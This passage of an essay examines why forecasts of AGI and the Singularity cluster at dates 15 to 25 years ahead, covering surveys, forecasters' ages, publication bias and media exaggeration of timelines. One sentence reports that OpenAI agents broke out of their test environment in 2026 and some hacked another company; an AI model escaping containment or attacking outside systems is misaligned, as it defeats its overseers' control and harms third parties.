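Von Foerster died in 2002 and would have turned 115 on the date he predicted for doomsday. The law doesn't strictly cover his prediction, because it applies to beneficial technologies and he predicted an infinite population. His case shows only that a date calculated by fitting a curve can fall far outside the lifetime of the person who calculated it.

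The nine forecasts from five well-known men illustrate the idea but are not a representative sample. The researchers whom Zhang's team surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 are a better group to examine. Their median forecast was 14 years later in the second survey, although under Maes's version it should not have changed.

Kelly also applied the law to a whole generation. Most baby boomers, born around 1950, would be dead by 2040, which was also the average date predicted for the Singularity and several other upheavals. If the boomers' lifespans explained the date, it should move later as younger people take over the forecasting, but it has moved earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert forecasts have moved in five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, and prediction markets and models based on computing power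 now centre on the 2030s. *AI 2027*, written by young forecasters, gives dates decades before they can expect to die.

### Always about twenty years away

Another explanation is that people of any age predict the Singularity about the same number of years ahead. In 1997 Finney remarked that it "stays about 20-30 years in the future". He thought people could guess at the next ten years of technology but had no real idea of anything beyond twenty, so they tended to put their wonders safely 20 to 30 years ahead. He asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted the Singularity for 2035, 55 years ahead, and Yudkowsky answered with the early calculation he attributed to Moravec.

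Yudkowsky asked in reply how safe 2008 was, a date only eleven years away. Finney accepted that 2008 fell outside his horizon but said few people would find that date reasonable. Two older predictions in the same message fit his remark well. In a story Vinge published in 1966, intelligence enhancement arrives in 1984, 18 years later. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine extrapolated the top speed of human travel and found that it would become infinite in 1982, 21 years later.

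The peak in Armstrong's early results was slightly closer than Finney's. Over a third of the 95 predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The share rose to 40 percent when dates more than 75 years away were excluded, compared with about 15 percent if the dates had been spread evenly over those 75 years. One reader who redrew the chart estimated the median date at about 2035, then 23 years away.

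Part of this peak may come from how Armstrong read the predictions. When someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. Armstrong and Sotala mention that he had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. Reading that phrase as a range puts the prediction at 15 years, which is inside the peak, instead of 30, which is outside it.

The paper also compared experts with non-experts, but the comparison was mistaken. It reported that both groups' predictions peaked in the 16 to 25 year band, which held 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Good, Moravec,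 Kurzweil and Brooks all appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession, with a wider band:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
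| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The samples behind these percentages are small, but predictions clearly differ between groups. People who work on AGI are four times as likely to name a date in the band as people outside AI and futurism, half of whom predict a date more than 75 years away. Some of the gap probably arises because optimists choose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this effect makes AGI researchers' predictions at most two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. Armstrong still found a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "everyone else".

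### Does a constant distance discredit a forecast?

If forecasters in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all gave a date twenty years away, they don't seem to have learned much from the decades in between. Armstrong and Sotala mention the unflattering explanation that a date 15 to 25 years away makes a forecaster's work look relevant, and if it proves wrong, the forecaster will already have retired. They also had reason to expect poor forecasts, because experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the date of human-level AI gets that feedback for decades.

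They thought the failed predictions supported the same conclusion. Fifteen predictions had already missed their dates, and the lengths of those predictions were much like the lengths in the whole set, so newer forecasts might share the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in this argument. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts "ten years", one "twenty" and one "thirty". By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up three of those six, but only three of the full nine. Short predictions fail first, so the failures should tend to be shorter than the whole set. If they are about the same length, newer predictions must be shorter than old ones, and forecasters' habits have changed.

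Comparing old and new predictions directly avoids the problem. AI Impacts found that the time between a public prediction and its predicted date was similar before and after 2000, with differences small enough to be due to chance. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But an early survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie had a median of 50 years, longer than most modern surveys, although its form apparently offered no option between 20 and 50. So the predicted wait in public statements has been roughly stable since about 1980, but it is less clear whether it was stable before then.

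Forecasters can also be honest when they keep placing the Singularity the same number of years away. Someone who thinks it has the same chance of arriving every year will keep giving the same expected wait, as a physicist rightly does for a radioactive atom that has not yet decayed. AI Impacts accepts that some reasonable starting beliefs about AI lead to forecasts like this.

Whether AI is like the atom depends on whether it still needs insight or only what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", meaning steady work and money. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have the idea that solves a major problem. If human-level AI needs an idea of that kind, forecasters may reasonably go on placing it the same number of years away for decades. If it needs only grind, each year of work should bring it a year closer. A forecaster who extrapolates computer prices is predicting grind, so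 if the predicted date moves back a year every year, either the trend has failed or the target was wrong. A constantly receding date therefore counts much more against a hardware forecast than against an admission that the date is unknown.

The predicted date no longer stays a constant distance away. In a comment on Grace's post, gwern pointed out that if researchers always named the same distance, their date should have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in the 2022 one. Instead it moved to 2059. Gwern called this a test of the Maes–Garreau law, and the result counts against that law as well as the idea of a constant distance, since the average age of researchers changes slowly. The date then moved much closer in the 2023 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers also expected 21 of 32 nearer milestones sooner than before. With a median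 18 years away at the end of 2024, researchers have only recently entered the range where Armstrong found public forecasters, by shortening their estimates.

Finney's remark also fits 2035 badly. That year was 42 years away when Eder argued for it in 1993, and it is nine years away now. A forecast that stays at 2035 can be tested when the year arrives, unlike one whose date is repeatedly postponed.

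## Why do dates in the near future attract attention?

A forecaster's age explains little about which year they predict for the Singularity, but readers may still care more about a year they expect to live to see. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote in his introduction to a July 2026 interview that Silicon Valley and the public "can't get enough" of AGI timelines. There are explanations from psychology, economics and the study of religion, though most of the evidence comes from research on other subjects.

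### Work, savings and children

A child who started school at five in 2026 will be 14 in 2035 and 77 in 2098, the later of the two median dates from the latest AI Impacts survey. Only the 2035 date has much bearing on what the parents should do now. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a mother walking home from her children's elementary school, stopped abruptly when she read AI insiders' posts about human extinction.

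Some people have changed their finances because they expect a catastrophe soon, and hardly anyone would give up a pension over one expected in 2098. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety. He told *The Atlantic* that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years, according to Jansatta's *Google Trends*. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

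The date when a proposal would take effect can change how people judge it. In 1981 the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told 145 students about a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Half heard that it would start the next year, and half in ten years, long after they had left. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments for the exam and whether they came from an expert commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to their source.

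If this carries over to Singularity forecasts, people who expect the Singularity in their lifetime would look harder at the reasoning behind a date, and people who think it is remote would go by the forecaster's reputation. But the students in the ten-year group would not have had to take the exam, whereas most people who hear "2036" will still be alive then. The experiment shows the effect of personal involvement, which is only part of what makes a date feel near.

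### Living long enough

Kurzweil's personal stake is survival. He wrote in 2005 that the Singularity would transform the ideas that give life meaning, "including death itself", and he uses the word "singularitarian" for anyone who has thought about what it means for their own life. His 2004 book with the physician Terry Grossman is subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. In 2024 he told the *Guardian* that he expected "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when each year of medical research would give people back the year of life they had lost to ageing. At the time, he was taking about 80 pills a day to stay healthy.

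Kurzweil is 78. An American man of that age can expect to live another nine or ten years, so he would probably live to see a breakthrough in 2032 but probably not one in 2045.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar argument for everyone now alive, leaving future generations aside. He assumes that an average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, life expectancy would be 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it today carried a risk *x* of killing everybody at once. Launching would still raise life expectancy if:

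(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33 percent.

In the calculation, a year of life in the 31st century counts as much as next year. Bostrom therefore also tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year. With a constant yearly risk of death *m*, a person's remaining life is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) instead of 1/*m*. The table applies his assumptions to people with different life expectancies and compares launching now with never launching.

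| Years a person has left without superintelligence | Break-even risk, all years valued equally | Break-even risk, 3 percent discount |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 87% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 62% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 96% | 34% |

Age hardly matters unless the future is discounted, in which case someone with five years left gains from a gamble that someone with sixty years left should refuse. Bostrom likewise concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable should.

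These are break-even points in a very simple model. In his fuller models, safety research lowers the risk over time, and the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

A personal stake can also make someone dread a near date. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

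Hope and fear both give people a reason to follow the forecasts, but neither is evidence about the year. A patient with a fatal illness can have a strong reason to hope that AGI arrives in 2030 without having any reason to expect it then. Bostrom uses his models to calculate what people should want if AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away, but he assumes those waits rather than predicting them.

### How far ahead people can picture

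*Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. The word "future" made respondents think of a time 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. They thought about the future less than the present, but worried about it more.

By these figures, 2035 has only recently become near enough to imagine. It was 20 years away in 2015, 15 in 2020 and 10 in 2025. Kurzweil's 2045 is now 19 years away. A date can therefore become easier to picture even if the evidence for it has not changed. Most people have some idea of whether they will still be working in 2035 and how old their children will be, so they can imagine the Singularity happening in a life they recognise.

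The range at which people struggle to imagine the future also overlaps with the 15 to 25 years at which Armstrong found the most AI predictions. Perhaps people place an event they cannot picture just beyond the period they can imagine clearly, much as Finney suspected. The overlap is only suggestive, since Tonn's respondents were not forecasting AI, and nobody asked Armstrong's forecasters how far ahead they could imagine.

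A larger American survey suggests a more gradual decline. For the Institute for the Future's *The American Future Gap Survey*, Jane McGonigal asked more than 2,800 adults in 2017 how often they thought about the future. About 27 percent rarely or never thought about their lives five years ahead, and 53 percent about their lives 30 years ahead. Even a Singularity in 2031 would therefore be too far off for more than a quarter of Americans to think about often.

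How far ahead people look may also depend on what worries them. In a follow-up with people who were easy to recruit, Tonn and Conrad (2007) found that those who worried about major issues such as global warming tended to think more about the future. Worrying may have led them to look further ahead, or people who look far ahead may find more to worry about. Either way, a distant date can hold people's attention, as climate scientists have interested millions of people in the temperature of 2100.

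### Distance and discounting

Economists have measured how much less people value things that come later. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The last answer implies a discount rate of about 19 percent a year. If people discounted the Singularity at that rate, an event in 2035 would matter to them 18 percent as much as one today, and an event in 2098 about a millionth as much.

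Probably few people care that little about 2098, and Thaler's respondents may have discounted the money partly because they doubted they would ever get it. Bostrom uses a lower discount rate, 3 percent, and counts the chance of dying before the date separately. The table applies his method to four dates, using his figure of 40 years of remaining life.

| Year of the event | Chance of living to see it | Weight after discounting | Both combined |
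|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 80% | 76% | 61% |
| 2045 | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| 2060 | 43% | 36% | 15% |
| 2098 | 17% | 12% | 2% |

If forecasts for 2035 and 2098 were equally credible, a person who cared only about their own life would have about thirty times as much reason to care about 2035. A person with five years left has the same 17 percent chance of seeing 2035 as the average person has of seeing 2098. Parents and grandparents would put more weight on the later dates, because they care about people who will outlive them.

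How far away an event is may also change how people think about it. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked people to describe activities that they would do tomorrow or next year. People tended to describe the steps of an activity if it was planned for tomorrow, and its purpose if it was planned for next year. For example, they might describe reading a science-fiction book as turning pages if they would do it tomorrow, but as broadening their horizons if they would do it next year. Similarly, a near Singularity might make people think of a mortgage or a job, while a remote one might make them think of the destiny of intelligence. But the experiment compared a day with a year, and 2035 and 2060 are both much further away.

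The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave groups of Americans forecasts that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to people's worries about jobs or to the policies they supported. This is the most relevant of these experiments, and it counts against the idea that a near date is enough to alarm people.

It does not measure attention, because everyone had to read the forecast they were given. A direct test would show people the same article under headlines with different years and count how many opened each version. Without such a test, the evidence that near dates attract more readers is indirect.

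### End-times expectation

Many people already believe that the world as they know it is about to end. In April 2022, Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39 percent said yes. Among evangelical Protestants, 63 percent did. A forecast that machines will soon end ordinary history might seem familiar to people who believe this.

But most of these believers do not expect to live to see the end. Only 10 percent of American adults thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, while 27 percent were not sure. Even among evangelicals, 21 percent expected this and 50 percent were unsure. People can evidently believe in the end times without expecting them soon. Pew asked these questions in a survey on religion and the environment, so the answers cannot show whether believers are more interested in AI forecasts than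 other people are.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both express a feeling of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a perfect new one, and a belief that people will be transformed so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the books by Moravec and Kurzweil, technology frees people from their bodies' limits.

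None of the three features is a date, so the comparison helps explain why merging with machines appeals to people, but not why a merger in 2045 would interest them more than one in 2145. Geraci (2024) does note in *Religion among Robots* that scientists, futurists and novelists have predicted the imminent arrival of human-level AI since the mid-twentieth century.

Others use the resemblance as an objection. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same six stages in religious and AI stories: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

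That conclusion does not follow. A real asteroid on course for Earth would produce much the same story, with a warning, panic, a threat to survival and, if all went well, a rescue. Thelot gives an asteroid as an example. Whether it hit would depend on its orbit, not on how closely the news resembled the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil replied similarly to critics such as the science journalist John Horgan, who wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one. Kurzweil said his dates came from data on the growth of computing. Those data may not support his dates, but we would have to check them to know.

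The resemblance weakens one argument for near dates, because if people enjoy this kind of story whether or not it is true, its popularity is poor evidence for it. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates that people have predicted for apocalyptic events. That record would count heavily against an AI forecast based on scripture, but the record of earlier technology forecasts is more relevant to one that extrapolates test results. The list is also a biased sample, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of the end of the world.

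### Friday 13 November 2026

Interest in a date can grow as it approaches even when hardly anyone believes the prediction. In the autumn of 2026, newspapers and social media rediscovered von Foerster's 1960 calculation that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that the *New York Post* posted on 30 October that the world would end in two weeks. Standart's *Ще се сбъдне ли предсказанието за фаталния 13 ноември 2026?* (2026) attributes the revival to the approaching date and adds that many accounts presented the paper as a secret scientific prophecy. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) reports that researchers in Vienna held a two-day "Doomsday Conference" on the limits of forecasting, ending on 13 November.

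The prediction had not become more plausible. Population growth had fallen behind the formula in the 1990s, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) and many other reports pointed out. Many readers treated the date as a joke. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) reports that, under one video, a viewer asked whether he still had to get up for work and another counted a Microsoft outage as the apocalypse.

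Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) also attributes interest in the date to superstition about Friday the 13th and to the Marvel film *Avengers: Doomsday*. None of these reports gives yearly counts of articles or searches, so it is unclear how much interest grew or how much of the growth occurred because the date was approaching.

The paper also attracted attention in 1960, when its date was 66 years away, far beyond the point at which Tonn's respondents could picture anything. Major publications covered it, and the comic strip *Pogo* made use of it. Von Foerster and his colleagues had named a Friday the 13th and warned that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Evidently, an exact day and a vivid phrase can attract attention even when the date is distant.

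The scare over 21 December 2012 also involved an exact day, but it was not based on a calculation that predicted catastrophe. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) explains that a cycle of about 5,125 years in the Maya calendar ended that day, and that surviving inscriptions do not show that the Maya expected a disaster. People can count down to an exact day regardless of why it was chosen. A forecast of "around 2035" gives them no exact day to count down to, so it may attract less of this kind of attention as 2035 approaches.

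### The surge of September 2026

Events can also cause sudden jumps in attention. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, and that calls from company heads for a slowdown added to it.

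*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier posts about resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and later 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

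Sharma's and Coxon's posts were only seven months apart, so whatever year readers had in mind was only seven months closer by the time of the second. That cannot explain why the second post's audience was more than a hundred times larger.

Naming a near date may have helped Coxon's warning attract attention. Sharma had written that "the world is in peril", and Leike that safety had lost out to "shiny products", but Coxon gave a deadline four years away. In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Jingnan, 2026), the radio host Sacha Pfeiffer singled out the line about the deadline as the "jaw-dropping" one.

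But much else had changed since February. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment, and some had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most Americans had turned against new data centres. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary attributes the response to persistent public pessimism about AI and growing anxiety inside the industry. Several of Coxon's colleagues also publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had given a similar warning in 2022 that attracted little notice, according to Reporter.gr's *AI*. In 2026, when he led a team at Anthropic, tens of millions of people saw his estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10 percent.

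Daniel Roher's documentary about AI risk came out in March 2026 and had less impact than he had hoped, but friends and family began calling him after Coxon resigned. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* also describes two parents who approached a congressman at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on.

The incidents, the insiders' support and the deadline all reached the public at about the same time, so we can't tell from this one case how much each contributed. The events seem to have mattered more than the date, because people had named near dates for years without attracting anything like this audience. Lichtenberg adds that once a claim starts to spread, people may find it more plausible just because they keep hearing it. This happens with both true and false claims, so 170 million views are not evidence that the danger will come by the end of the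 decade.

Alarm does not always change behaviour either. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) suggests that many people who read about Coxon went back to using a chatbot within the hour.

### Reasons to attend and reasons to believe

People can have good reasons to focus on a near date even if they think it is probably wrong. If the Singularity comes in 2070, there will be decades to prepare, but if it comes in 2035, most of the preparation has to start now. Someone who gives 2035 a 10 percent chance may therefore sensibly spend more time on it than on a later date they think is more likely.

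How likely a near-term Singularity must be to justify a decision depends on the decision. A 10 percent chance could justify a government paying for emergency plans, or a student choosing skills that would be useful either way, but not a saver giving up a pension, because there would be a 90 percent chance of still needing the money. Soares needs a probability close to his own estimate to justify his choice, and if the true chance is only just above one half, there is still an almost 50 percent chance that he will need a pension.

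Hope and fear about the Singularity don't make 2035 more likely. To see whether they have influenced a forecast, a reader can ask whether the same argument would give the same year if its author were thirty years younger. The extropians' calculation from computer prices seems to pass this test because it doesn't use anyone's lifespan, but its inputs are uncertain enough that hope or fear could still influence which values they chose.

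Wishes can also affect predicted dates through plans. People predicting when they will finish a task tend to think about when they want and intend to finish, not how long similar tasks took them before. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. The head of an AI company who names a year for AGI is partly predicting when the company will finish its own project, so this bias may well apply. An outside forecaster who extends a trend has no project to finish, but may make the same mistake by starting from the company's target.

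## Are near dates more likely to be published and repeated?

People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish their forecasts than people who expect it later. If they publish more often, the published dates will tend to be earlier than those most researchers would give, even if every forecaster is honest.

Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI in 15 years and the other 60 expect it in 60 years. Their median forecast is 60 years. Now suppose that 30 percent of the first group publish their forecasts, compared with 10 percent of the second. Readers will find twelve forecasts of 15 years and six of 60, so the published median will be 15 years.

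Real opinions are more spread out, which makes the shift smaller. In the table, the chance of publishing falls steadily as the expected wait gets longer.

| Expected wait | Researchers | Share who publish | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| 25 years | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| 35 years | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 45 years | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| 60 years | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The 100 researchers have a median of 35 years, but the 20 published forecasts have a median of 25.

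### Who speaks up

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect near dates to be publicized more than distant ones. Someone who thinks human-level AI is ten years away is usually more concerned about it, and so talks about it more, than someone who thinks it is a hundred years away. Publishers probably also prefer the more worrying book. People are also more eager to state a belief if they think others don't share it, though this should favor very late dates as well as very early ones.

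Writers can also leave out late dates because they are describing an earlier year. Suppose ten authors each write a book about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, since the others don't expect it to exist yet in the world they are describing. The median of the dates in these books will be in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

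People who compile forecasts can make a similar mistake. In the collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, the compilers included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor about the Turing test, but omitted Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass by 2029. They also recorded several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and omitted everyone who chose the other two answers. AI Impacts has since corrected at least some of these entries.

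AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people to estimate the effect of selective publication. This effect should be smaller in surveys, because most people agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes little effort. The median dates from surveys were typically about one decade later than those from public statements, and at most two decades later. AI Impacts concluded that selective publication makes the median public statement less than a decade too early. But the comparison was rough and did not control for most other differences between the groups, so the effect could be larger than that or close to zero.

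### Who enters the field

Surveys of AI researchers can't remove a bias that arises earlier, when people decide whether to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts public statements made since 2000 by the forecaster's field:

| Group | Statements | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
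| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

AGI was a small specialty in those years, but its researchers made nearly a third of the statements. The median for the whole collection therefore depends heavily on whose statements were included.

About 85 percent of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher, according to *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015). The reason could be their expertise, the optimism of people who choose such work, or a tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Grace looked at the spread of each group's dates, but all three explanations would produce much the same pattern.

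Later events slightly favour expertise over selection as the explanation for the AGI researchers' earlier dates. AI researchers in general have since moved their median much closer to the AGI researchers' 2033, after AI improved faster than they expected. That doesn't rule out selection, since people who join a field out of optimism can still turn out to be right.

Discounting early dates because of who gives them can also be a mistake. In 2021 Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates or selected for them, and his median was about 2060. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he moved to about 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By mid-2024 he was at 2035, which he thinks was at least partly because he had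 spent a lot of time around people with earlier dates. Both evidence and the people around a forecaster can therefore influence a date, and it is hard even for the forecaster to separate the two influences afterwards.

### From "plausible" to "predicts"

Journalists decide whether to report a published forecast and how much of it to include. Research on AI news has mostly examined its themes and tone, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). For example, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of thirty years of *The New York Times*, which found that mostly optimistic coverage had become more critical by 2016. Such studies don't show how often journalists reduce a forecast's range of years to a single year, so the evidence for that comes from individual cases.

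A clear case began in April 2025, when Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AGI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI would arrive, but thought it "plausible" that developers would build it by 2030. They used this as a planning assumption and, because there might be little time left, concentrated on safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing methods. They gave no probability for 2030. A month earlier Hassabis, who runs the company, had said that AGI would probably take five to ten years, which put 2030 at the early end of his range.

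In his newsletter *Import AI 407*, Clark (2025) used the title "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030" but called this "a possibility" in the text. Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, has "predicts" in its headline and quotes the researchers' uncertainty only near the end. NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* said the paper had "predicted the doomsday scenario". Madhyamam's *Human-like intelligence by 2030* claimed the paper had predicted that AI could "permanently destroy humanity" by 2030, although Shah and his colleagues gave no date for that.

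All but the last of these reports include an accurate version of the claim, but someone who read only the headlines would have seen a firm date. A headline can also be accurate and still give only the early end of a range. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Even an expert who thought there was a 5 percent chance of this could agree with that statement.

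Newspapers made a subtler mistake with *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, several implied that its authors had been confident of 2027, which was only the most likely year, and then compared it with the median date from a newer model. The median often comes later than the most likely year. Someone could give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2031. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s as the date when AI could code by itself, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by less than three years. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

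Repetition can also make one source look like several. In August 2026, Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cited "a 2025 study" of over 8,000 predictions by experts. The source was probably AIMultiple's chart of pooled dates. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* counted 8,590 predictions for that chart in May 2025. A reader who sees both the article and the chart may think two teams reached the same result independently.

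### Money, urgency and reputation

A near date can help a company raise money and hire people. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about AGI from company leaders, draws on earlier research into how technological promises attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true. If investors pay for more chips because they expect AGI by 2030, the chips may bring AGI closer. A company's interest in an early date therefore doesn't make the date wrong.

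Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI keep attracting venture capital because they are hard to check. On this view, a vague date is more useful to a company than a near one, because a company that promises AGI in 2027 can be shown to be wrong in 2028. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether investors respond to dates.

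The translation company Translated shows how a firm can present progress in its own product as a sign that the Singularity is near. For eight years it tracked how long human editors needed to correct its machine translations. That time was slowly approaching the time they needed to correct human translations, and the company expected the two to match within about a decade. "We are approaching singularity in AI," its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, announced, according to PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*. But a program that translates as well as a person would not be the Singularity under any of the usual definitions.

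Other companies may prefer to calm people down, because talk of machines beyond human control could frighten customers or invite regulation. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed such talk as "made up" in the summer of 2026, when Altman and Musk were saying that the singularity had arrived. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang's business interests could have explained his agreeing with Altman and Musk. They could also explain his denial, as an attempt to avoid regulation. His interests are therefore poor evidence of why he said what he did.

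Near dates make campaigners' warnings more urgent. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told *Fortune* that the DeepMind researchers had indicated that AGI could arrive "at almost any time". That was stronger than what they wrote. They had also assumed that AI would improve without large sudden jumps, which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's claim. He may well have believed what he said, and campaigners who name a year also take a risk. *AI 2027* drew headlines about a postponed apocalypse when the dates behind it slipped.

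Academics have more reason to keep early dates to themselves, since colleagues may think them unscientific. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded to the DeepMind paper that AGI was too loosely defined to evaluate rigorously. This criticism is fair and applies to late dates too, but people who publish early ones are more likely to hear it. This pressure would make the published median later, the opposite of the effect AI Impacts describes. Nobody has a good estimate of how many academics stay silent for this reason.

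AI Impacts names only two plausible sources of substantial bias in AI predictions: the optimism of people who become experts and the selective publication of early dates. Commercial interest could add to both, but its effect would be hard to measure separately because the people with the most to gain from an early date often know the most about unreleased systems.

### Samples, probabilities and scores

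Surveying a defined group removes much of the bias in who speaks, because it includes people who would never have written an article about AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a 2023 survey, also checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely than others to respond. Neither step corrects for bias in who becomes a researcher, so a survey also needs informed people from outside the field.

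Giving probabilities for several different years would make headlines less likely to mislead readers. "Plausible by 2030" could mean a 10 or a 60 percent chance. If Shah and his colleagues had published probabilities of 15 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040, a journalist could still have led with 2030, but readers could have seen what the headline left out. People who collect forecasts also need to keep those that say something won't happen by a given date, like Kapor's.

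Scoring gives forecasters a reason not to exaggerate. The Brier score, a common rule, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster privately thinks an event has a 20 percent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.16. If she says 60 percent to get attention, her expected score doubles to 0.32. But a forecast for 2035 is scored in 2035, after she has already benefited from the attention.

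### Bets

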